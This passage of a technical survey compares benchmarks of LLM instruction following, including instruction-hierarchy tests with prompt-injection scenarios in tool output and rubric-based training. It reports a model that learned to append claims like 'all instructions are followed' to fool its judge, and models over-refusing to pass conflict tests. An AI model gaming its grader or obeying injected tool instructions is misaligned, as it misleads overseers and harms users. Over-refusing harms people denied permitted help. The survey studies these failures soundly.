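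The challenge instruction had no visible effect, and 55% of participants in study 2 never received a challenge. The human coders often disagreed about which turns counted as challenges, but this matters little because challenges were so rare.

These results look very different from GPT-4o's 86.5% on SysBench's style constraints, probably partly because a formal tone, or gentleness towards an unhappy user, fits how developers already train chatbots, while withholding praise and raising objections go against that training. An instruction like "gently challenging" would also be hard to test with a single-turn checklist, because no particular reply has to contain a challenge. The failure becomes obvious only when someone counts challenges over many conversations.

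Following the prompt didn't guarantee a good outcome either. The prompt instructed the agent to get participants to settle on a choice, but in study 2, participants it asked more often reported more doubt about their career plans at the end, even after the researchers controlled for initial doubt. This correlation doesn't show that the asking caused the doubt, since the agent asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people may have ended up more doubtful anyway. The amount of praise had no detectable link to any outcome.

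GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the audit doesn't show whether a current model would ignore the same instructions. Nepal and colleagues treat their figures as a dated baseline and recommend repeating the audit whenever the model changes. They expect the gap to persist because training and benchmarks reward what is easy to score, but that argument has weakened as developers have begun to train models on rubrics that cover tone and meaning, as AdvancedIF's do.

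They suggest rewriting vague rules so that a developer can count violations. For example, "Do not be overly agreeable" could become a limit of one praising phrase per reply, with none in a reply that asks the user to decide. They haven't tested whether models would follow the new wording better, but a developer could at least see when a model broke the rule. Neither prompt produced challenges, so they propose having a second model write one counterpoint per session.

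## IHEval and IH-Benchmark: system instructions that conflict with the user's

If the travel app's developer sets a limit of 120 words and a user asks for a 300-word list, the model has to choose one instruction and then carry it out, and it can fail at either step. A 300-word list obeys the user instead of the developer, while a 130-word list suggests that the model chose the developer's limit but miscounted. Unlike SysBench, benchmarks of the instruction hierarchy focus on such direct conflicts, and most also test the model without a conflict.

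### OpenAI's ranking of sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed the ranking that most of these tests use. The system message comes first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the output of tools such as web search. They argued that models were easy to manipulate because the models gave the same priority to a developer's instructions, a user's message and text from a stranger's web page.

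A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a system message sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should. It shouldn't become a gardening helper, which contradicts its role, or explain the Navier–Stokes equations, which are unrelated to that role. The model should ignore such instructions where possible and otherwise refuse.

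For compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across priority levels and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. The trained model resisted manipulation much better, including kinds that were not in its training data, but it also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

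### IHEval: one task in three versions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *IHEval*, which has 3,538 examples across nine tasks. It ranks four sources: the system message, the current user message, the conversation history and tool output.

| Group | Tasks | Instruction that should prevail | Conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule following | 2 | The system message sets a format | The user asks for an incompatible format |
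| Task execution | 3 | The system message assigns a task, such as listing the verbs in a text | The user's message asks for a different task |
| Safety defence | 2 | The system message protects a password | The user tries to get around the protection |
| Tool use | 2 | The user asks for something that requires a tool | The tool's output contains another instruction |

Programs score all nine tasks, so the results don't depend on a judge that might itself side with the user.

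Each task comes in three versions. In one example, the user wants a business proposal for a sweatshirt company in Bremen:

- **Reference:** A single user message asks for the proposal and requires at least five sections, with each section name between asterisks.
- **Aligned:** The format rules move to the system message, and the user only asks for the proposal.
- **Conflict:** The system message stays the same, but the user also asks for at most three sections, with names in square brackets.

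The program checks for five sections and asterisks in every version. A model that fails the reference version probably can't produce the format at all, so its failure in the conflict version is weak evidence of whose instruction it prioritized. The conflict score therefore needs to be compared with the reference score.

The table shows average scores over the nine tasks for six models from 2024.

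| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 91.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6% | 85.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6% | 84.2% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9% | 85.1% | 30.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.5% | 86.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3% | 78.8% | 14.0% |

Llama had the highest reference score but the lowest conflict score, so lack of ability doesn't explain its poor handling of conflicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

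The gap between reference and conflict scores slightly exaggerates the effect of conflict, because some models did worse as soon as the instructions were spread over several sources. On one tool task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.1% in the reference version, 7.9% in the aligned version and 7.8% in the conflict version, so it was failing even when the instructions didn't conflict. The aligned score is a better baseline for measuring the effect of conflict.

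Wording also affected which instruction models followed. In one task, the system message is an instruction to translate a math problem into Spanish, and the user's message is an instruction to solve it. When both were worded plainly, models averaged 28.3%. This rose to 50.6% when only the system message was made stricter, calling for a translation and nothing else, and fell to 10.4% when only the user's message was made stricter. Under the hierarchy, the user's tone shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues also added a paragraph stating the hierarchy to the system message, but it made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, while GPT-4o's tool-use score fell from 63.2% to 56.0%.

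The two-turn version of the formatting task suggests that models favour the newest instruction. The six models averaged 79.6% when the earlier exchange followed the system message's format, and 59.5% when it used a conflicting one. When the current user message also asked for the conflicting format, the average dropped to 17.7%. But when the researchers put the required format in the current user message, models scored 84.2% despite the conflicting history. System messages always come first, so a model that follows the latest instruction will look as if it ranks users above developers.

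### Control Illusion: swapping the two instructions

A model may also follow one of two conflicting instructions because of what it asks for. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Control Illusion* with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French, capitals or lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They combined each pair with 100 everyday writing tasks and ran every combination twice, swapping the constraints between the system and user messages, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

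Without the swap, a model can pass without following the system message's instruction. Suppose the system message asks for lowercase and the user asks for capitals. A model that always writes in lowercase passes, but it fails when the two instructions are swapped. These three imaginary models illustrate the difference.

| Model's habit | System wants lowercase, user wants capitals | System wants capitals, user wants lowercase | Average |
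|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system message | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the user | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always writes in lowercase | 100% | 0% | 50% |

To measure such preferences separately, the researchers put both constraints in the user's message, in both orders, so that neither had a higher rank. If a model meets only constraint 1 in a share $R_{c1}$ of responses and only constraint 2 in a share $R_{c2}$, its bias is

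$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}$$

A value of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means the model met constraint 1 three times as often as constraint 2. Many of the biases were stronger than 0.5. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, answers of more than ten sentences over short ones, and leaving keywords out over including them. Other preferences varied by model. For example, Qwen2.5 7B preferred answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B preferred answers over 300.

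Some of this bias may reflect difficulty rather than preference. A response in capitals except for one lowercase letter meets neither constraint, so it doesn't count as a choice of capitals. Writing entirely in capitals was also among the hardest constraints in IFEval++, even for strong models.

The next table shows how often models met a constraint given alone, how often they met only the system message's constraint when it conflicted with the user's, and how often they met only the higher-priority constraint when the prompt labelled the constraints and specified their priority.

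| Model | Constraint on its own | Conflict with the user | Conflict, labelled and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Constraint bias can't fully explain these results, because a model that ignored the source and always met the constraint it was biased towards would average 50%, and four of the models scored far lower. Some responses met neither constraint, but these four models probably also favoured the user's message. The last column suggests that much of the problem is in choosing between the constraints, since the models met the right one far more often when the prompt specified which took priority. This worked better than IHEval's general statement of the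 ranking, perhaps because the model no longer had to work out which rule applied to which instruction.

The models seldom told the user about the conflict. Qwen mentioned it in 0.1% of responses, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, at 20.3%. Llama's responses that mentioned the conflict still followed the user's constraint more often than the system's. GPT-4o almost never followed the user's constraint after mentioning a conflict, but about half of those responses met neither constraint.

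### IH-Benchmark: newer models and a wider range of conflicts

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), at the security company HiddenLayer, released *IH-BENCHMARK* in July 2026. A revised version has 2,323 conflict scenarios in two tracks. In the system–user track, a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system message. In the user–tool track, the user makes an ordinary request, but an email, web page or other tool output contains an instruction to do something else. Another 365 control scenarios contain no conflict.

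One system message forbids the word "example". The user either asks the model to say it or asks what "e.g." means and requests a couple of examples. Models passed 85.8% of tests with direct requests like the first, and 83.1% of those with indirect requests like the second, where the conflict with the rule is less obvious. Other rules concern permitted topics, output formats, confidential data and which tools the model may use. Programs score most scenarios, and an LLM judge helps with the rest.

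The revision covers 32 model configurations, each tested five times, and the table shows eight of them. Scores weight each category of rule equally. The control column gives scores on ordinary requests in the system–user track, and the last column divides the system–user score by the control score.

| Model | System–user conflicts | User–tool conflicts | System–user controls | Conflict ÷ control |
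|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% | 97.2% | 88.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 57.2% | 98.1% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 86.8% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 94.8% | 63.7% |

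The best models now resolve nearly all of these conflicts as the ranking requires, although better models account for only part of the rise in scores since IHEval. GPT-4o met the system message's constraint in about half of the formatting conflicts in IHEval and Control Illusion, but scored 79.9% on IH-Benchmark's system–user formatting rules. IH-Benchmark therefore seems easier, and scores from the three tests aren't directly comparable.

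Following the system message also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in tool output, as Grok's results show. In the user–tool track, models resisted drastic actions better than small changes to their answers. On average, they passed 94.0% of scenarios where the tool output contained instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 46.2% of those with instructions to add a disclaimer.

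Stronger wording helped here as it did in IHEval. On 99 matched sets of direct requests, the average score rose from 78.3% with a one-sentence rule to 93.2% when the system message also said to ignore attempts to override it. A third version also required a specific refusal, and the average fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. Replies that kept to the original rule but lacked the prescribed refusal also failed, so the lower scores don't mean that models broke that rule more often.

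### Passing by refusing

A model that refuses to discuss "e.g." won't use the word "example", so it passes. Refusal also passes many user–tool scenarios, because the model usually only has to avoid following the instruction in the tool output and needn't finish the user's task. Refusal doesn't satisfy every rule, since a refusal in English still fails a requirement to answer in French. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, warn in *IH-Challenge* that models trained on conflicting instructions can learn to over-refuse as a shortcut.

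Controls detect this because a model passes them only by completing an ordinary request while respecting the system message. A model that refused everything would do well on prohibitions but fail the controls. IH-Benchmark's leading models passed at least 98% of controls in both tracks, so their scores didn't come from blanket refusal. McCauley and colleagues also had a judge review 10,000 passing responses to user–tool conflicts, and about 96% had fully or substantially completed the user's task.

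McCauley and colleagues report conflict and control scores separately. The division in the table's last column comes from Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), who use it in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* to compare models across four benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark:

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{A^{\text{conflict}}}{A^{\text{reference}}}$$

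Here $A$ is the model's score with or without the conflict. The ratio makes sense when a model fails ordinary requests because it lacks the ability, since it removes that weakness from the comparison. GPT-4o's ratio on IHEval is 76%, and Llama 3.1 70B's is 15%.

The ratio can mislead when a model fails controls by refusing too much. A model that passed 95% of conflicts but refused 40% of ordinary control requests would get 158%. Chen and colleagues treat any ratio above 100% as a sign of over-defence, but the same distortion can occur below that level. DeepSeek V3.1 passed fewer conflicts than MiniMax M2.5 but got a higher ratio because it also failed more controls. Anyone using the ratio should also check the control score.

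Controls work better the more closely they match the conflicts. In IHEval, the conflicting and control versions share the same task and scoring. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) also matches them closely, replacing only the conflicting text with compatible text. IH-Benchmark's user–tool track has just 66 controls for 1,824 conflicts. Ordinary requests may also be too easy a test, since the model Wallace and colleagues trained over-refused mainly when requests resembled attacks.

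### Agreement with a chosen ranking

A response counts as correct in these tests if it follows a particular policy. In IHEval, a model fails if it asks the user which instruction to follow or tries to satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues defend this policy by pointing out that a developer may not want a translation bot to discuss elections or a shop's bot to answer questions about competitors. The policy seems less obviously right for the travel app, whose developer may have meant 120 words as a default and be happy for users to ask for more.

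The ranking can also vary. Bolliger and Jäger use five levels, from highest to lowest: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Under this ranking, a user whose settings specify German should get an answer in German even after asking for one in English, though many people would expect the newer request to take precedence. Tool output doesn't always rank lowest. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system that tells its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decisions then carry the system's authority, even though they arrive as tool output.

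A low score may therefore mean that a model follows a different policy, such as letting users override developers on format. A developer who wants that behaviour could reasonably prefer the lower-scoring model. But no sensible ranking of sources explains a model that favours an instruction to write in lowercase whether it comes from the developer or the user, or that switches which source it obeys when one instruction is worded more insistently.

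## AdvancedIF: all three settings under one grading method

Most of the benchmarks so far test one setting, each with its own constraints, judge and scoring rule. A model may therefore score lower on SysBench than on IFEval even if it follows system prompts as well as it follows user messages. AdvancedIF, which He and colleagues released in November 2025, allows a more direct comparison because it uses the same judge and scoring rule for all three settings.

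| Setting | Items | Criteria per item | Turns per item | What the items test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 402 | 7.44 | 1 | Many constraints in one message, such as tone, length, spelling and conditions |
| Carried context | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 | Instructions and details from earlier in the conversation |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 | Standing rules on safety, format, tone, language, voice products or tools |

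The carried-context items cover all four MultiChallenge categories, plus role play, prohibitions and sudden changes of topic. As in MultiChallenge, some items test whether a model remembers a fact or stays consistent, rather than whether it follows a rule.

### How experts wrote the items

Experts from the data company Surge AI wrote every prompt. For the multi-turn items, they first chatted with a model that Meta provided, then wrote the final message. Every tested model reads the same conversation and writes only the last reply. Each prompt's author also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people reviewed. This helps because the author knows what the instructions were supposed to mean.

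In one example from the data that the team collected to train its own judge, the user asks for a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks. The table paraphrases the rubric's criteria and shows an expert's verdicts on one response.

| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Recommends five to eight hikes | Yes |
| Puts each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header | No, only bold |
| Follows each header with one to three short paragraphs | Yes |
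| Orders the hikes from shortest to longest time | Yes |
| Ends each section with the time | Yes |
| Gives times in hours and minutes, in a set format | Yes |
| Replaces two trails from the previous answer | Yes |

The response meets six of the seven criteria, but its headers lack italics and underlining. It therefore fails under AdvancedIF's task-level pass rate, described earlier, which requires a response to meet every criterion.

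### Scores in 2025

The table shows the share of items on which each model met every criterion. All the models except GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering.

| Model | Single-turn | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
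| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

He et al. also ran the four reasoning models with as little reasoning as possible, and concluded that reasoning helps models follow instructions. Full reasoning added an average of about 7 points on single-turn items, about 4 on carried-context items and only 1 on system prompts, where GPT-5 did marginally better with minimal reasoning. Single-turn items may benefit most because they contain more rules about length and spelling, which a model can plan for and check.

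All five models scored highest on single-turn items, and He et al. conclude from this that multi-turn instruction following is harder. But the settings have different numbers of criteria, which also affects an all-or-nothing score.

### Adjusting for the number of criteria

Reversing the earlier formula for the pass rate, $A = p^k$, gives an estimate of how often a model meets a single criterion, assuming that it meets each of the $k$ criteria independently:

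$$p = A^{1/k}$$

For GPT-5 on carried-context items, this is $0.739^{1/6.08}$, or about 95.1%. The next table shows the same calculation for every score, using each setting's average number of criteria.

| Model | Single-turn | Carried context | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.1% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.4% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
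| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 94.8% |

Single-turn items still look easiest, so the researchers' conclusion holds. But carried context now looks harder than system prompts for all five models, while in the published scores it was harder only for GPT-4.1.

If GPT-5 had met criteria in every setting as often as it did in single-turn items, it would have passed about 89% of carried-context items and 83% of system-prompt items. It actually passed 74% and 73%. System-prompt items have more criteria than single-turn items, which explains about 4 points of the 14-point gap between them. Carried-context items have fewer criteria than single-turn items, so the number of criteria explains none of that gap.

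These estimates are approximate because criteria are not independent. Yoon and colleagues published both kinds of score for some smaller models on AdvancedIF's single-turn items, which allows a check of the method. Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, passed 41.1% of items. Taking the root of that figure gives an estimate of 88.7% of criteria met, but the model actually met 77.8%. Its misses were clustered, and the average failed response missed almost three criteria. Variation in the number of criteria per item also raises the estimate.

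The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high. The order of the settings is more reliable, but only if failures cluster about equally in each. They might cluster more in system-prompt items, since a model that abandons its assigned role or answers a question it should refuse could fail half the rubric at once. If so, the true rate for system prompts would be further below the estimate, and perhaps no better than the rate for carried context. Measured criterion-level scores for each setting would give the true rates.

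### Other differences between the settings

The system-prompt items are also the longest conversations in the benchmark, averaging 11 turns compared with 8 for carried context. Comparing these two settings therefore means comparing two kinds of multi-turn conversation. If length were the main difficulty, the system-prompt items would probably have the lowest rate per criterion, but they don't appear to. A rule stated at the start may be easier to apply than one a model has to piece together from several messages, some of which revise earlier ones.

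The selection of items also limits the comparison, because the experts kept a prompt only if a model's final reply failed to follow its instructions. If that model normally failed 10% of single-turn requests and 40% of carried-context ones, it would have failed 100% of the selected items in both settings, and the difference in difficulty would have disappeared. As with MultiChallenge, the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

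### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI's o3-mini grades every response. It receives the whole conversation, the response and the rubric, and answers each question in the rubric. When He and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on a separate set of responses, it had an F1 score of 0.723.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. If these are $P$ and $R$, then

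$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose experts find 100 unmet criteria, and the judge flags 80 as unmet, 65 of them correctly. Its precision is 81%, its recall is 65% and its F1 is 0.72. An F1 of 0.723 therefore doesn't mean that 72.3% of verdicts are right. The figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether "positive" refers to met or unmet criteria.

Even a few judging errors matter under an all-or-nothing rule, because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole response. GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single-turn items, so if the judge's mistakes were independent, the judge can't have wrongly failed more than about 2% of the criteria there. It may make more mistakes in an 11-turn conversation, where it has far more text to check, but He and colleagues don't report its accuracy by setting. Some of the gap between settings could therefore come from the judge's errors.

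### Scores in 2026

Published scores for newer models give the share of criteria met, so they can't be compared with GPT-5's 77.9%. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports AdvancedIF scores of 85% for Microsoft's own model and 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that met each criterion independently 86% of the time would pass only about a third of items with the average number of criteria. If missed criteria were concentrated in the same items, it would pass more, but how many more is unknown.

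The same report offers some evidence that AdvancedIF reflects what people notice. On IFBench, Microsoft's model beat Sonnet 4.6 by 69% to 50%. On AdvancedIF the two scored nearly the same, and human raters who compared their responses to 1,276 everyday tasks also found no clear difference in instruction following. Surge AI supplied both those raters and AdvancedIF's experts, so the two results may reflect some of the same assumptions about what a good response looks like.

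Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists ComplexConstraints scores for models from late 2026, including 73.7% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 70.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't substitute for AdvancedIF results because ComplexConstraints has its own prompts and much longer rubrics.

### Training a model on rubrics

He and colleagues also used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's openly released models. Surge's experts wrote the training prompts, but writing a rubric for each would have taken too long. The researchers therefore trained three copies of Llama:

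- The first learned from thousands of expert examples to write a rubric for a new prompt.
- The second learned to grade. It imitated experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts, then practised on about 14,000 more, with a reward for agreeing with the experts. Its F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's.
- The third learned to answer prompts. It received a reward of 1 if the second copy judged that it had met every criterion, and 0 otherwise.

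| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single-turn | 60.7% | 66.4% | 5.7 |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 51.0% | 56.4% | 5.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompt | 42.4% | 51.5% | 9.1 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4% | 58.1% | 6.7 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% | 2.9 |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% | 0.1 |

Because o3-mini graded the AdvancedIF responses and a different model supplied the rewards, the gains probably don't come only from learning one judge's preferences. But Surge's experts wrote both the benchmark and the training prompts, which may make the two unusually similar.

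He and colleagues point out that leading models have already saturated IFEval, but Llama's 90% was still about six points below the best scores, so saturation doesn't explain why it barely improved. More likely, practice with rubrics does little for the exact counts and formats that IFEval checks. Training on program-checked constraints doesn't reliably help with AdvancedIF either. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B's single-turn pass rate fell from 18.1% to 12.4% after this training, while the rate for Qwen3-4B with reasoning rose from 41.1% to 44.6%.

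Surge AI has since used AdvancedIF to test whether other rubric training carries over to new prompts. The company reports that after training on 1,000 examples, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of criteria on unseen ComplexConstraints prompts, up from 57.9%. It then added AdvancedIF as an external benchmark, arguing that a test written by the same people as the training data can't detect a failure to generalize. Surge also helped build AdvancedIF, however, so a gain there is weaker evidence than a gain on a benchmark by unrelated authors.

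### Full credit or partial credit

The researchers also trained Llama with two other rewards. A reward equal to the share of criteria met produced an average AdvancedIF score of 53.6%, compared with 58.1% for the all-or-nothing reward. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two, but the mixture's listed scores in the three settings average 52.8%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

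All-or-nothing rewards have an advantage on AdvancedIF because they match the way it scores responses, but they are harder to earn when rubrics are long. A model that met each of 20 criteria independently 80% of the time would earn a reward on about one attempt in 90. If every attempt at a prompt earns 0, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Llama was less likely to have this problem because it already passed about half of AdvancedIF's items before training.

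### Responses that praise themselves

In the team's early experiments, Llama learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. In one example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model follows each of its five jokes with a note on how it meets the requirements, then revises one joke and prints the whole set again.

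The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every training rubric. One requires a response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete response that doesn't break off in its last sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem, but support the claim with examples rather than a count.

A more accurate judge also helped reduce the model's self-evaluation. One prompt asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. With ordinary Llama as judge, the trained model wrote an invitation, tried to count its exclamation points, and rewrote it repeatedly. With the specially trained judge, it wrote one invitation and no self-evaluation. That invitation still missed the requirements, with ten exclamation points and a first paragraph of 34 words instead of about 50.

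### How other developers train for the three settings

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes training Beam, a model with downloadable weights, on similar settings. For its simplest tasks, Reflection adds program-checked constraints to real users' requests, putting the constraints in a developer message 70% of the time and in the user's message otherwise. A response earns a reward only if it passes the program's check and a judge decides that it really answers the request. Reflection added the judge because models trained with the program's check alone learned to avoid the task, as happened with IF-RLVR.

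A second set of tasks has about 22 judged criteria per prompt. Reflection also found that an all-or-nothing reward led to more responses that were fully correct than partial credit or a mixture of the two. This supports He and colleagues' result, despite the error in their figures. Beam's IFBench score improved by 24.7% during reinforcement learning.

Beam's multi-turn training targets four behaviours. In terms of the packing-list example, they would be:

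| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Keeping a standing instruction | The user bans commas in turn 1, and the ban still applies in turn 6 |
| Applying a conditional instruction only when its condition holds | The user wants prices in pounds whenever the model recommends a purchase |
| Combining a conversation-wide rule with a requirement for one turn | The comma ban applies as usual, but this answer must also be a table |
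| Replacing an earlier instruction | The user changes the limit from 120 words to 80 |

This is narrower than AdvancedIF's carried-context category, since every task involves an explicit instruction, and closer to what developers usually mean by following instructions over a conversation. As in AdvancedIF, the model writes only the final reply to a stored conversation, so this training gives it no practice in recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

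Microsoft AI trained its model on constraints in system, developer and user messages, including some that conflict. Programs check the constraints they can, a judge grades the remaining criteria, and a separate model rates general quality. Microsoft doesn't add these rewards together. In one of its methods, a less important reward counts only when all of the model's attempts at a prompt tie on the more important one, so better prose can't make up for a broken instruction. Microsoft also found that rubric-based grading encouraged longer responses, so it added a penalty for responses outside the normal range of lengths for the prompt.

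## ComplexIF: whether more constraints or longer conversations cause the failures

In Multi-IF, the number of constraints grows along with the conversation, so either could cause a falling score. The same problem affects *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), in which GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 93% in turn 1 to 40% in turn 10. ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, sets the numbers of constraints and turns separately. It has ten-turn conversations with one constraint and four-turn conversations with three constraints.

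### How the pipeline builds a task

ComplexIF has two parts. The verifiable split uses program-checked constraints, and its tasks go through six steps:

1. **Topic.** A language model takes a request from an existing benchmark, such as InFoBench or Multi-IF, and removes every requirement about length, format or wording.
2. **Constraints.** The pipeline draws one to three of IFBench's constraints and fills in details such as keywords. Six constraints leave no room for any other, such as answering only with a listed option, so they always appear alone.
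3. **Conversation.** A simulated user, also a language model, plans 4 to 10 messages about the topic. It may ask only for content, so the plan can't contradict the constraints.
4. **Placement.** The first constraint goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model works each constraint into the user's wording, and a program discards the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
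5. **Replies.** GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant, and the simulated user adjusts each planned message to what the assistant said.
6. **Filter.** The same model writes up to eight versions of the final reply. The task stays only if at least one version meets every constraint.

In one finished task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. In turn 3, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In turn 4, the user asks only for a more elegant version. The tested model receives the earlier turns as a fixed history and writes that last version. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and started the next with "Sea-light".

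The filter left 2,243 tasks. Xu and colleagues then removed unsuitable tasks and some of those with the most common constraint types, leaving 1,245 spread evenly over the seven conversation lengths. Of these, 573 have one constraint, 457 have two and 215 have three.

The rubric split has 1,471 tasks, 529 of them with a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks by moving AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics to new topics. Each task has 1 to 20 yes-or-no rubric items, with a median of 6. Programs check about a fifth of the items, and an LLM judge checks the rest. In one task, the system prompt describes a social media expert whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who should admit this when asked about later trends. The user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone and included an emoji, but gave its advice as if it were up to date.

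### Results for 14 models

The table shows the share of tasks on which a model met every constraint. The rubric scores are averages over three judges.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
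| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 64.5% |

Models met 37.5% of individual format constraints and 90.6% of rubric items. The format constraints come from IFBench, which deliberately uses difficult ones, while some rubric items require little more than an emoji, so the gap doesn't show that format is generally harder than meaning.

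The five proprietary models reasoned before answering, but eight of the nine open-weight models did not, so the table understates what the open models can do. However, about 4% of the proprietary models' responses on the verifiable split were empty, partly because of their providers' content filters, and these count as failures.

### What each added constraint costs

On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of tasks with two and 12.5% of tasks with three. The relative drop is similar for strong and weak models. With three constraints, most models' pass rates fall to about a third of their single-constraint rates, and those of the two Gemini models fall to about half.

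Models pass tasks with two or three constraints more often than they would if they met each constraint independently. Based on each model's rate of meeting individual constraints in tasks of the same size, independence predicts average pass rates of about 17% for two constraints and 6% for three. This fits Xu and colleagues' calculation, which puts the actual pass rates 3.0 and 6.0 points above the prediction. Assuming a fixed rate of 33.4% per constraint exaggerates the difference, because models met individual constraints 40.1% of the time in two-constraint tasks and 37.6% in three-constraint tasks. The fixed rate predicts pass rates of only $0.334^2$, or 11%, and $0.334^3$, or 4%.

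The remaining excess means that successes cluster in the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met 46.9% of the constraints in two-constraint tasks. Its results break down as follows.

| Constraints met | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 22% | 28% |
| One | 50% | 39% |
| Neither | 28% | 34% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the clustering to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. Among the 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models answered, 36% were failed by every model and 4% by none.

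They also conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet, because the constraint-level rate doesn't fall. Other evidence suggests otherwise, including Harada and colleagues' results on combined instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 program-checked constraints in a single message. The average share of constraints met started at about 72% and fell by about 8% of its previous value with each added constraint.

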